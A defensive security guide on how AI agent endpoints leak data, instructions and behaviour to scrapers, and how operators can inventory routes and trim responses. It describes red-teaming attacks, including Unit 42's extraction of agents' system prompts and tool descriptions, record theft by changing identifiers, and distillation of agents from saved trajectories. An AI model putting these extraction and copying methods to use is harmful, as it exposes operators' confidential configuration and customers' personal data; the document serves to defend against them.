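# Scraping of AI agent endpoints and how to limit what agents reveal

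## What an agent endpoint reveals and why that is a security matter

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks in steps, calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any outside program the model can use, such as a database, a search engine or a payment service. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers the ability to choose among tools a defining feature of agents, and says agents are used in customer service, finance and healthcare. Users and other programs send requests to an agent and receive its responses through an endpoint, which is a network address or interface.

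Anyone who can send requests to an agent endpoint can save its responses. Endpoint scraping is the systematic collection of those responses to reuse what they reveal. With enough responses, a scraper can build a cheaper imitation of the agent, reconstruct its operator's instructions, or assemble a copy of the records it draws on, all without breaking into a server.

Scraping an agent endpoint is different from two similar-sounding problems. In one, an agent browses the web and copies other people's pages. In the other, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them sends its user's data to the attacker. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to the parts of an agent and their risks, puts this kind of leak and the theft of information by direct questioning under one heading, "sensitive data disclosure", but the two need different defences. An operator can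 stop a leak to a third party by restricting the emails an agent sends or the links it opens. Those restrictions don't stop a scraper, who takes the information from the response the agent has to send to be useful.

### One request to a support agent

A fictional online shop has a support agent that answers questions about returns and can look up 40,000 orders. The agent sends its tool results with each reply. A customer opens the shop's app and asks whether she can still return a pair of boots.

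The app sends the user's question to the endpoint with a token that proves the user has logged in. The server checks the token to establish who is asking, a step called authentication.

The next component is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context and tools, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the agent harness. The harness assembles the text the model reads, starting with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the customer's message. In its system prompt, the shop tells the agent to allow returns within 30 days of delivery, offer a voucher before a refund, and send any customer who mentions a lawyer to a member of staff. The harness also adds a description of each tool, including its inputs and outputs.

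The agent then searches its retrieval store, the collection of documents or records it consults to answer a request, and finds the paragraph of the returns policy on footwear. It calls the order lookup tool, and the database returns the whole record: the boots, the price, the delivery date, the customer's name, address and telephone number, what the shop paid its supplier, and a staff note about an earlier refund claim.

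The model uses this material to generate a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In the trace, it works out that the boots arrived 12 days ago and the policy allows 30. If the record had shown two deliveries, the model might have called the tool again. Google describes planning in agents as a loop in which new results change the plan. Finally, the agent replies that yes, she has 18 days left.

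The trajectory of this run is the ordered sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The customer sees one sentence of it, but her phone receives the complete tool result, because the shop's developers wanted to show a picture of the boots beside the answer and found it easiest to send everything. The result includes the supplier's price, which she can read by inspecting her phone's traffic.

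### Behaviour, instructions and data

A scraper may want to copy the agent's behaviour, such as which returns it accepts, how it words a refusal and when it calls which tool. A rival shop could send several thousand invented questions about returns, save the replies and use them to train its own support agent. This is distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is adversarial when the teacher's developer has not authorised it. If the shop rents its model from an AI company, the rival copies both the shop's rules and manner and some of the ability that the AI company paid to train. Some endpoints make copying easier by returning numbers with the text, such as logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software converts these scores into probabilities.

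Other scrapers want the agent's instructions and configuration, meaning its system prompt, tool descriptions and settings. A customer who learns that a shop's agent offers a voucher before a refund will refuse the voucher. Google warns that attackers can steal system instructions through repeated queries, and Unit 42 showed how this works on an investment assistant it built from three agents: a coordinator that talked to customers, an agent that gathered news, and an agent that managed share portfolios. Customers could contact only the coordinator, but they could ask it to forward a question to either of the other agents by name. The researchers extracted each agent's instructions and tool descriptions this way. The attacker in these scenarios is an ordinary end user starting a new session.

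Unit 42 built the assistant in two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and ran the same attacks on both versions. Most of the attacks worked on both, so the team blamed insecure design and configuration. Because Unit 42 built the target itself, the test shows that these attacks are possible but not how often deployed agents are vulnerable to them.

An agent endpoint can also expose the records and documents that the agent can reach. A scraper might gather names and addresses from the shop to sell to fraudsters. In another of Unit 42's scenarios, a user obtained a different user's data by changing the reference that pointed to the record. Unit 42 recommends a more careful system prompt and a content filter to prevent the theft of instructions, but for the stolen record it rightly lists only checking the tool for vulnerabilities, because no system prompt can make up for a database tool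 that lets any customer retrieve any record.

Data is such a large target because the agent can access far more of it than one answer needs. OpenAI uses the term "reachable surface" for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Answering the customer's question about her boots requires one order, but the agent's lookup tool has a single login to the entire order database, so the agent's reachable surface includes all 40,000 orders.

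A single output that reveals too much can serve all of these purposes. The order record that the shop's endpoint attaches to its reply contains personal data, and its field names reveal how the shop has configured its lookup tool. The question, record and answer together also make a better training example than the answer alone, because a student model can learn from the record which facts the agent had.

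### An old fault in web software

Output over-exposure means returning information that the requester either does not need or is not entitled to. For example, a customer asking about a return is entitled to see her own address but does not need it for that request, and she is not entitled to see the supplier's price.

Web developers knew this fault well before anyone deployed agents. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a largely volunteer community that publishes security guidance, described it as "excessive data exposure" in *The Ten Most Critical API Security Risks* (2019). An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or services from another. In excessive data exposure, the server sends a full record and relies on the client, the program on the user's device, to hide part of it.

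OWASP illustrates the fault with a surveillance system. An administrator creates an account for a security guard who should have access only to certain buildings. When the guard opens his mobile app, it requests the list of cameras on the site. The server returns every camera on the site, each with an access token for its live picture, and only the app limits what he sees to the cameras in his buildings.

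The usual cause is that developers, for convenience, write one general function that converts a whole record to text and use it everywhere. The shop's developers did much the same when they passed the tool result straight to the app.

OWASP gave the fault its highest score for ease of exploitation, since an attacker only has to read the traffic. It also noted that automatic tools usually miss the fault, because telling legitimate data from data that should have stayed on the server requires an understanding of the application. A scanner pointed at the shop's endpoint would find a valid order record with nothing in it to mark the supplier's price as confidential.

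A person can do better by comparing what the user interface shows with what the API returns, as Y-Security's *Testing for Excessive Data Exposure* (2026) recommends. On the shop's agent, this test would find the problem at once, because the screen shows one sentence and the response contains a full record. The test would not be enough for every agent, because an agent also writes the text on the screen. If the reply to the customer quoted the staff note about her refund claim, the screen and the response would match, and both would reveal too much.

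OWASP has since merged the fault with "mass assignment", in which a client can change fields that it should not be able to change, according to the 2023 release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*. In both cases, the server checks that a user may open a record but fails to check the user's access to each field within it. The merged category is API3:2023, Broken Object Property Level Authorization, and an auditor who finds the shop's exposed supplier price can file it there.

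### Where the lists for language models put it

OWASP keeps a separate list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and published the current edition on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). Endpoint scraping falls under three of the list's ten headings, depending on what the scraper takes.

Data that an agent reveals falls under LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP ranked the entries using a practitioner vote, weighted at three-quarters, and an analysis of recorded incidents, weighted at one-quarter. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. Sensitive information disclosure came second, and it was the only entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agreed. This is decent evidence that language-model applications leak, but weaker evidence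 about scraping in particular, because vulnerability databases record software flaws and a customer who saves the answers she receives seldom gives anyone a reason to file a report.

Instructions and configuration fall under LLM08, Hidden Context Exposure, which the 2025 edition called System Prompt Leakage. OWASP widened the entry to cover tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the model's input that the end user does not see. Invicti reports that, in OWASP's view, such exposure makes other attacks more effective. Someone who has read the shop's system prompt can write a better prompt injection (an input that diverts a model from its operator's instructions), and someone who has the tool descriptions knows which tools are worth misusing. OWASP advises operators to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context and to keep secrets out of it.

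Behaviour fits the existing risk categories least well. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* deals mainly with requests that exhaust computing resources, but it also covers extracting a model through its API and using a model's outputs to fine-tune a functional equivalent. The category is now LLM06, and Invicti's account of the new version focuses on attackers who trigger expensive computation at little expense to themselves. An auditor who reads the heading that way could easily overlook the rival shop, which pays for its requests and never strains the server.

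OWASP first published another list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The shop's agent fits both descriptions, so its operator needs both lists.

MITRE ATLAS, which many security teams use alongside OWASP's lists, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps all ten entries to specific versions of ATLAS and eight other frameworks. An auditor can therefore record the shop's faults under LLM02, LLM06 and LLM08 and look up the corresponding ATLAS techniques in the appendix.

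### Why a valid login does not settle the matter

The shop needs access control, which consists of authentication and authorisation (deciding what an authenticated user may do). In particular, it needs to check that customers can retrieve only their own orders. But access control normally checks one request at a time, so it may not stop a scraper who is a paying customer and makes only permitted requests.

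The rival could open an ordinary account, ask a question about returns every seven minutes, and collect about 200 replies a day, or 10,000 within fifty days. Any customer may ask any one of those questions. The harm comes from collecting the replies, which rules about single requests don't cover.

Operators of other web services have already faced this problem. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* describes the abuse of legitimate API workflows, such as excessive purchases and reservations. A single reservation is normal business, but a buyer who makes a thousand can shut out everyone else. OpenAI similarly notes, about agents, that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder may take there. It also cautions that disclosure cannot always be undone. Even if the shop closes the rival's account on the fiftieth day, the rival keeps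 the 10,000 replies it has already collected.

The name on the account may not help much either. A scraper can buy access through a proxy network, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. The operator then sees those accounts but not the people who read the answers. So the operator has to look for patterns across requests and accounts, which can mislead. For example, a small retailer who resells the shop's boots may have dozens of legitimate questions a week. A detector's false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or accounts that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 per cent, a shop with 5,000 honest customers would wrongly flag 50 of them.

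## Listing the endpoints and everything they return

An operator cannot limit responses it does not know about, so the first step is to list every route to the agent and everything each route returns. Besides the customer app, which the shop's developers think of as the endpoint, the same agent or part of it may answer through a chat widget on a partner's website, a public API, a cloud marketplace that resells it, a test copy, a tool server, or an interface for other companies' agents. A scraper can use whichever route has the weakest protection.

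### Finding every route

OpenAI recommends an inventory of pilot and production agents that records each one's owner, its purpose, and the data and systems it can reach. An operator worried about scraping should also record who can get an answer without logging in, which can be tested by sending each route a request from outside the company's network with no credentials. A single request may mislead, because some agents ask for a login only when a question requires it. The shop's agent, for example, could answer fifty questions about returns before a question about an order triggered a login. Microsoft (2026) lists this on-demand login as an exposure in its guide to common faults in agents built with Copilot Studio, its low-code tool for building agents.

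The shop's inventory might look like this:

| Route | Where the shop finds it | Who can get an answer without logging in |
|---|---|---|
| Customer app and web chat | The app's network traffic | Nobody |
| Embedded widget | The code of partners' web pages | Anyone, for questions about policy |
| Public API | The list of API keys the shop has issued | Nobody, though a former partner still holds a working key |
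| Cloud reseller | Contracts and marketplace listings | Nobody, but the shop sees only the reseller's account |
| Test deployment | Hosting bills and public certificate records | Anyone, with a copy of last spring's orders behind it |
| Tool server for order lookup | The agent's configuration | Anyone who finds the address |
| Agent-to-agent interface | A file at a fixed address on the shop's website | Anyone can read the description, but only partners can send tasks |

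Staff listing the endpoints are more likely to forget a test deployment than the app they use every day. Microsoft warns that a published agent still accepts requests after people stop using it, and outsiders may find a forgotten one before staff do. Embrace The Red's *Protect Your Copilots* notes that links to a company's agents can turn up in search results and in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

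The operator can search the same places for its own names and domains. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for tool servers in eleven public sources, including code-sharing sites, software package registries, directories of tool servers, search engines for internet-connected machines, and certificate transparency logs, which publicly record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. No single source was adequate, so it helps to search all of them. The operator should also repeat the search often. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6 per cent had disappeared 72 hours later. Some may only have been offline for a while, but an annual inventory would still miss many short-lived deployments.

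Administrative logs are a poor substitute for searching for endpoints. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that Copilot Studio failed to log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication and publication from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four event types it had reported were missing from some logs again, and this was still happening in March 2026. A company that relied on those logs could have missed an employee turning off an agent's login requirement.

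One agent can also give access to another. Copilot Studio's Connected Agents feature lets every agent in the same environment use an agent's knowledge and tools. eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* reports that Microsoft turned the feature on by default for new agents, and that researchers at the security company Zenity advise operators to assume that anyone on the internet can reach an agent that has it on. This assumption is cautious but sensible until the operator has checked which agents in the environment are public.

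### What discovery features disclose by design

Some routes exist partly to describe the agent to strangers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. When a client sends the request *tools/list*, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema (a formal definition) of its inputs. A model needs this information to choose a tool and call it correctly.

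A collector can use the same list as a catalogue. Suppose the shop's order tool has the description "returns the full order, including supplier cost and staff notes" and takes only an order number. From the listing alone, a stranger learns which confidential fields exist and that he may be able to collect them by trying one order number after another. Padilla points out that the MCP specification does not require authentication for this listing. An operator should therefore require a login before the server lists anything, and write descriptions that would do little harm if they leaked.

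The protocol's current specification changes what an auditor should look for. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every server must support a new request, *server/discover*, which returns the server's identity, capabilities and supported protocol versions. Servers should also identify themselves in the metadata of each result. Tool lists no longer vary between connections, so operators who hid tools by tailoring the list to each session need another method. Lists and stored resources now carry a "public" or "private" label that controls whether shared intermediaries may keep a copy. If the shop's server labelled a customer's order "public", a cache outside the shop's control could keep a copy.

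The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent find another and delegate work to it. An agent's operator publishes a file describing the agent, called an Agent Card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the card's contents: the agent's name, purpose and network address, how to log in, and a list of skills, each with a description and sometimes sample requests. Someone who wants to copy the shop's agent can start their list of questions with those sample requests.

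The team probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. At that rate, searching the web at random for agents to scrape would be slow. But a rival already targeting the shop needs only one request, because websites all keep the card in the same place. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, that location has changed once, when version 0.3 renamed the file from agent.json to agent-card.json on 30 July 2025. An auditor should check both names in case an old card is still online.

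An operator can publish a short card and share the details only with partners. The A2A Project suggests requiring authentication for the card, or having a registry return a limited card to the public and a fuller one to authenticated partners. Google Cloud's reference for the card includes a field that indicates whether an agent has such an extended version. But the extended version may add nothing. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, the documentation for a commercial agent service, states that its extended card is identical to the public one, so an operator using that service would have to treat everything on the card as public.

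### Capturing the raw response

To see what a route returns, an auditor has to record the network traffic. A browser's developer tools can do this for a web chat. For a phone app, the auditor can use an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the app and the server and saves what passes through. The auditor can then use the saved files for Y-Security's comparison of screen and response.

The auditor should save each response's headers, body, and size, and how long it took. Many agents stream their replies in small pieces as the model generates them, so the auditor should record every piece and when it arrived. A finished transcript would leave out anything the app displayed and then deleted.

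The choice of questions also affects what the audit finds. A simple question about the returns policy may produce a clean response, while a failed order lookup produces a page of error text. For the shop, a reasonable set would include an ordinary question, one that needs two lookups, one the agent should refuse, and one about an order that does not exist. The auditor sends the set through every route, first without a login and then as an ordinary customer. Using invented customers keeps real records out of the audit files.

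Agent-to-agent interfaces return more than replies to messages. In A2A, a client can also request the state of a task or a list of tasks. For each task requested, Vectara's service returns the status, the conversation history and any files or other results the agent has produced. The auditor should make these requests too, and check that one partner cannot retrieve another partner's tasks.

### Deciding field by field

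For each field in the saved responses, the operator asks who needs it and what a collector could learn from it. Most of the fields in the shop's table are common in agent responses, whatever the business:

| Field | Who needs it | What a collector learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The customer | How the agent applies the returns policy | Keep |
| Intermediate messages | The customer, as a sign of progress | The steps the agent takes and their order | Shorten to fixed notices such as "Checking your order" |
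| Tool names and arguments | Developers | Which tools exist and how to call them | Remove |
| Tool result | The app, for the picture of the boots | Contact details, supplier price, staff note and database field names | Shorten to the picture and product name |
| Document identifier | Developers | How the shop names its documents and roughly how many it has | Remove |
| Source passage | A customer who wants to check the answer | The exact wording of stored documents | Keep for published policies, remove for internal ones |
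| Error text | Developers | Software names, file locations and parts of database queries | Shorten to a plain message and a reference number |
| Model name and version | Developers | Which model to rent for an imitation | Remove |
| Token counts | Billing staff and API customers who pay by the token | The length of the hidden instructions | Restrict to those users |
| Timing of each step | Developers | Which questions trigger a search or lookup | Remove |
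| Streamed text later withdrawn | Nobody | What the shop's content filter tries to hide | Remove by checking text before sending it |

If the endpoint also returns token probabilities or reasoning traces, they belong in the table as well.

A collector can use token counts to estimate how much text an agent adds to a customer's question. Suppose a customer sends a 12-token question and the endpoint reports 1,912 input tokens. The other 1,900 tokens are the system prompt, the tool descriptions and whatever the agent retrieved. By comparing questions that need a policy document with questions that don't, a collector can estimate the length of each part. API customers who pay by the token can fairly expect to see the count, so the shop can restrict it but can't remove it for everyone.

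Timing is harder to hide, since anyone can measure how long a reply takes. Padilla sent one MCP server a request that pointed it at an internal address of its cloud provider. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which was evidence that the server had tried to contact the address. If the shop refused requests for nonexistent orders quickly and requests for other people's orders slowly, anyone could tell which order numbers are real. Removing the timing field would not prevent this, so the shop would have to make both refusals take about the same time.

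A filter that checks a reply after the app has begun to display it may withdraw text too late. Suppose the agent starts to quote the staff note about the refund claim, the filter flags the sentence, and the app replaces it with an apology. By then the customer's phone has received the sentence, and a scraper's program will have saved it. Checking the whole reply on the server before sending it prevents this, but the customer has to wait longer for the first words. Checking one sentence at a time shortens the wait, but it may release the first half of something that looks confidential only as a whole.

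Whether to return the source passage is the hardest decision in the table. Customers can trust an answer more when they can read the policy behind it, and a published policy is not secret. But a scraper can piece together internal documents from the passages in many replies. Someone can also guess from an identifier such as "returns-policy-14" that there are thirteen other documents to ask about, so a link to the public page is a better way to show the source.

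### Exposures in 2025 and 2026

McHire, a recruitment site that 90 per cent of McDonald's franchisees used, had a chatbot named Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, applied for a job through the site in June 2025. As they recount in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, they tried prompt injection on Olivia without success. Then they followed a small link meant for Paradox staff, entered 123456 as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

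From there, the researchers watched the requests the site made when it displayed an applicant. One request contained a record number, and when they lowered the number, the server returned another applicant's record. It included the applicant's name, email address, telephone number and address, and a token for logging in as them. The server checked that the researchers were logged in but not whether they were allowed to see the record.

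Carroll and Curry say that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai disputes part of this in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), saying that most of the records were chat interactions with no candidate attached. The researchers' own test application was number 64,185,742, so the figure may count records rather than people. Only seven records are confirmed as taken, all by the researchers, and five of them contained personal information. Paradox.ai says that its logs show no other outsider using the account.

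The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed the faults. It also announced a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults. The company admitted that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019 and that its penetration tests had missed the faulty endpoint. An inventory with a column for test accounts could have caught the unused account. McDonald's did not comment to Communications of the ACM, but the magazine relays a statement in which McDonald's said it had ordered Paradox.ai to act immediately. A company that rents an agent should ask the supplier about staff logins and test accounts.

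Krebs on Security (2025) reported that, around the same time, malware stole a Paradox.ai developer's login details, including some for accounts belonging to large corporate customers. Paradox.ai confirmed the theft and said that few of the passwords were still valid. The 64 million reachable records should not be counted as part of this theft, since there is no evidence that the thieves took any of them.

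Copilot Studio agents usually lack authentication because of an employee's choice of settings. Microsoft says that makers turn authentication off for a test, leave it in its default state, or think it optional. Embrace The Red describes someone who selected Microsoft's login, got an error message, and switched to "No Authentication" to make the agent work. The product now recommends a Microsoft login by default and warns makers who turn it off, while they design the agent and again when they publish it. Administrators can also forbid unauthenticated agents across the organisation, which is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone heeding a warning. Microsoft says unauthenticated agents are surprisingly common but doesn't give a count of them or of any records taken.

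*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live tool servers on the internet, and 3,233 of them (40.55 per cent) offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one was a company's internal customer database, which its operator had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, telephone numbers and physical addresses. The team reported the fault (CVE-2025-61510) but did not mention anyone taking the records.

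Other scans give very different percentages because they measure different things. Padilla found that 91.8 per cent of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a user's account. Some of those servers may still have required credentials, since Zhou and colleagues found that 29 per cent of theirs used fixed tokens or API keys instead. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 14,353 servers and put unauthenticated network exposure at 6.83 per cent after correcting for false alarms, but its sample included servers with no remote address. The 40.55 per cent figure is the most relevant for an operator who wants to know how often a tool server on the public internet has no login at all.

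### Separating diagnostic access

Developers may object that they need the details that the shop's table removes for debugging. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't return her boots, the final answer won't show whether the model misread the policy, the search found the wrong paragraph, or the database returned an old delivery date. Google recommends logging an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning, partly for debugging.

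But developers can see these details without the server sending them to the customer's phone. The server can store the full trajectory and return only a random reference number with the answer. If the customer complains, she quotes the number, and a developer with permission to read diagnostic records looks up the run. The shop can give that permission to a few people, limit how long it lasts, and log each use. Partners who build on the public API can receive documented error codes, which let them fix their requests without seeing the shop's database queries.

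A server should check who is asking before it returns detailed information. Under the current MCP specification, a server must not send log messages unless the client's request asks for them. This makes ordinary responses smaller, but a scraper can ask for the messages too. The protocol is phasing out this logging feature and suggests that remote servers use OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting operational records, which can send the diagnostics to the operator's own systems.

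The stored records need limits too. Google warns that logs containing whole interactions can become a vulnerable store of sensitive information. OpenAI's minimum for an agent's logs includes who started the task, which tool the agent used, and the result, with sensitive content minimized or redacted. To diagnose most faults in the shop's agent, a developer needs the delivery date and the policy paragraph but not the customer's telephone number. The endpoint inventory should also include the diagnostic system, with a test of its login, since Carroll and Curry got into McHire through the staff login.

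## Estimating how much behaviour can be copied from visible outputs

Even after the shop cuts its responses down to the fields its customers need, every reply contains the agent's answer, and a rival can train a model on those answers. How well that model copies the agent depends largely on what else the rival can see.

### From saved replies to a student model

The rival starts by choosing prompts. A student model does best on the kinds of request it was trained on, so the rival wants questions about the shop's ordinary business and awkward cases, such as worn boots or a missing receipt. It can write a few dozen by hand and have a language model produce thousands of variations. It then sends them to the endpoint and saves each question with its reply.

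Some replies will be wrong, incomplete or refusals, so the rival filters them. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) describes a strict filter that keeps only runs where the teacher reached the correct final answer. The developer must already know the answers to use it. A rival shop rarely knows the right answer under another shop's returns policy, but it can ask the same question several times and discard inconsistent replies.

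Finally, the rival trains the student, which is usually an existing model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The training software gives the student a question and the beginning of the teacher's reply, and the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the weights so that the token the teacher actually produced becomes more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss:

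L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the question, N is the number of tokens in the teacher's reply, yₜ is the token at position t, and θ is the student's weights. p(…) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the question and the earlier tokens of the reply. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the reply. A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the student assigns it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, so training changes the student most where it would have written something else.

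The formula needs nothing from the teacher except text, so a rival can do without token probabilities.

### What a trajectory adds

Suppose the rival saves the question about the boots with the reply "Yes, you have 18 days left". The question doesn't mention a delivery date, so nothing in it explains the 18. A student model that trains on thousands of such pairs will learn the shop's tone and the usual range of answers, but it will also learn to state a number of days without checking anything.

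A trajectory supplies what is missing. The run from the shop's agent contains three training examples, each of which pairs a situation with the action the agent chose in it:

| What the student reads | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|
| The customer's question | A search for the returns policy on footwear |
| The question and the policy | A call to the order lookup tool |
| The question, the policy and the order record | "Yes, you have 18 days left" |

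*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* gives a compact notation for this. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a trajectory as a system message s, a task u, and a series of pairs (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁) and so on, in which a is an action and o is the observation that follows it, such as a tool result. With that notation, the loss for a trajectory, before averaging over tokens, is:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | s, u, a₀, o₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁; θ)

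The student reads the observations but doesn't have to predict them, since the sum covers only the actions. Developers call this masking, and *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) uses it to train small agents. In the shop's case, the student learns to look up the delivery date and use it. Without masking, the student would also be trained to guess the date, which only the database can supply.

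*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that saved trajectories cover only the situations the teacher encountered. If every saved lookup succeeded, the student has no example of what to do when one fails, and a student makes mistakes that its teacher would not. *Student-Centered Distillation* addresses this by letting the student attempt tasks and having the teacher correct single steps. A scraper who wants the same benefit has to return to the endpoint with the student's mistakes, so closing the scraper's account after the first collection still cuts off those corrections.

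The shop can hide trajectories more easily than the company that supplies its model. A developer who uses a model through an API often runs the tools, so the model has to send each tool call to the developer. The shop runs the order lookup on its own server and can keep the call and the result there.

### What experiments have managed to copy

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Florian Tramèr and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider could copy simple models, such as logistic regressions and decision trees, almost perfectly by querying commercial prediction services. Those models are small enough to be reconstructed from a modest number of answers, which isn't true of a large language model.

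Arnav Gudibande and colleagues had less success with imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters thought the imitations were good. But tests of ability showed little improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, because the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. The models did improve when the data concentrated on one task. A support agent has a narrow job, so the failure of broad imitation is only weak evidence that the agent would be hard to copy.

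Recent experiments train students on whole runs, or trajectories. *AgentTune* (2026) trained its own 9-billion-parameter teacher and used it to teach two much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to answer legal questions by searching for evidence in steps. It compared untrained students with students trained on answers alone, answers with generated reasoning, full trajectories, and trajectories with the tool results masked. Masked trajectories gave the best score on both benchmarks. On CUAD, a benchmark about legal contracts, a half-billion-parameter student scored 45.8 on its first attempt after training on masked trajectories, and 41.0 after training that included the tool results.

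The experiment supports hiding trajectories, since a collector who can get only answers has to use one of the methods that scored lower. But an operator can't use the scores to estimate how much of its own agent's behaviour could be copied, because the developers owned the teacher and could record everything it did, and legal research may reward stepwise searching more than questions about returns do. To get that estimate, an operator would have to train a small student model on its own endpoint's outputs.

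Training a student model on an agent's runs can also make the student worse at other tasks, according to *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models*, because acting in steps with tools differs from most of what it learned before. This would matter to a company building a general assistant, but not to a rival that only wants to handle product returns.

Some copying needs very little data. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) studies an attacker with an ordinary customer's access to a proprietary agent. For each kind of task, the attacker picks one example and queries the agent on it until a run succeeds. With help from another model, he turns that run into a skill, meaning reusable guidance that a weaker agent under his control can follow. The weaker agent then does tasks of that kind by itself.

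The shop's returns policy would be easy to copy with this method. A rival could work out the 30-day limit and the voucher offer from a few dozen conversations and put them in the system prompt of any competent model. The number of conversations needed depends on the behaviour being copied. Imitating a leading model's skill at debugging large programs takes far more examples, because that skill can't be written down as a page of rules.

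### What the copying costs

A collector who wants one million responses of 2,000 output tokens each needs two billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at $20 per million output tokens. The $20 is a round assumption, and an operator should replace it with its supplier's current price.

The sum leaves out the tokens the model reads, which can cost more than the ones it writes. An agent rereads the growing record of its run at each step. Suppose each run starts with the 1,912 input tokens from the earlier example and takes five steps, each adding 400 output tokens. The model then reads 13,560 tokens per run, excluding tool results. At an assumed $4 per million input tokens, a million runs would add about $54,000, although many providers discount text the model has recently read.

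Filtering also raises the price, because a collector who discards half the responses must buy two million to keep one million. The collector must also pay for writing prompts, obtaining accounts, training and testing the student model, and the staff who do this work. Even so, the outputs themselves are cheap for a company that can afford to train a large model.

Smaller collections cost even less. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Under the same assumptions about length and price, 5,000 answers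 would cost $200. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

The rival shop would pay nothing for the tokens, because customers use the support agent free of charge. If the 10,000 replies average 100 tokens each, the shop being copied would pay $20 for them at the same price.

### The campaigns against Claude and Gemini

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers used proxy networks to get around this.

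The developers wanted different things:

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use and the coordination of tools |

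A collector can benefit from a model's outputs without imitating them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The model being trained writes its own answers and learns to produce the kind that score well, so even a mark out of ten can be useful training data.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A collector that can switch this fast has automated most of the work, and an operator that improves its agent can expect renewed interest from collectors.

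Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says the metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. These claims are more specific than most such accusations, but Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

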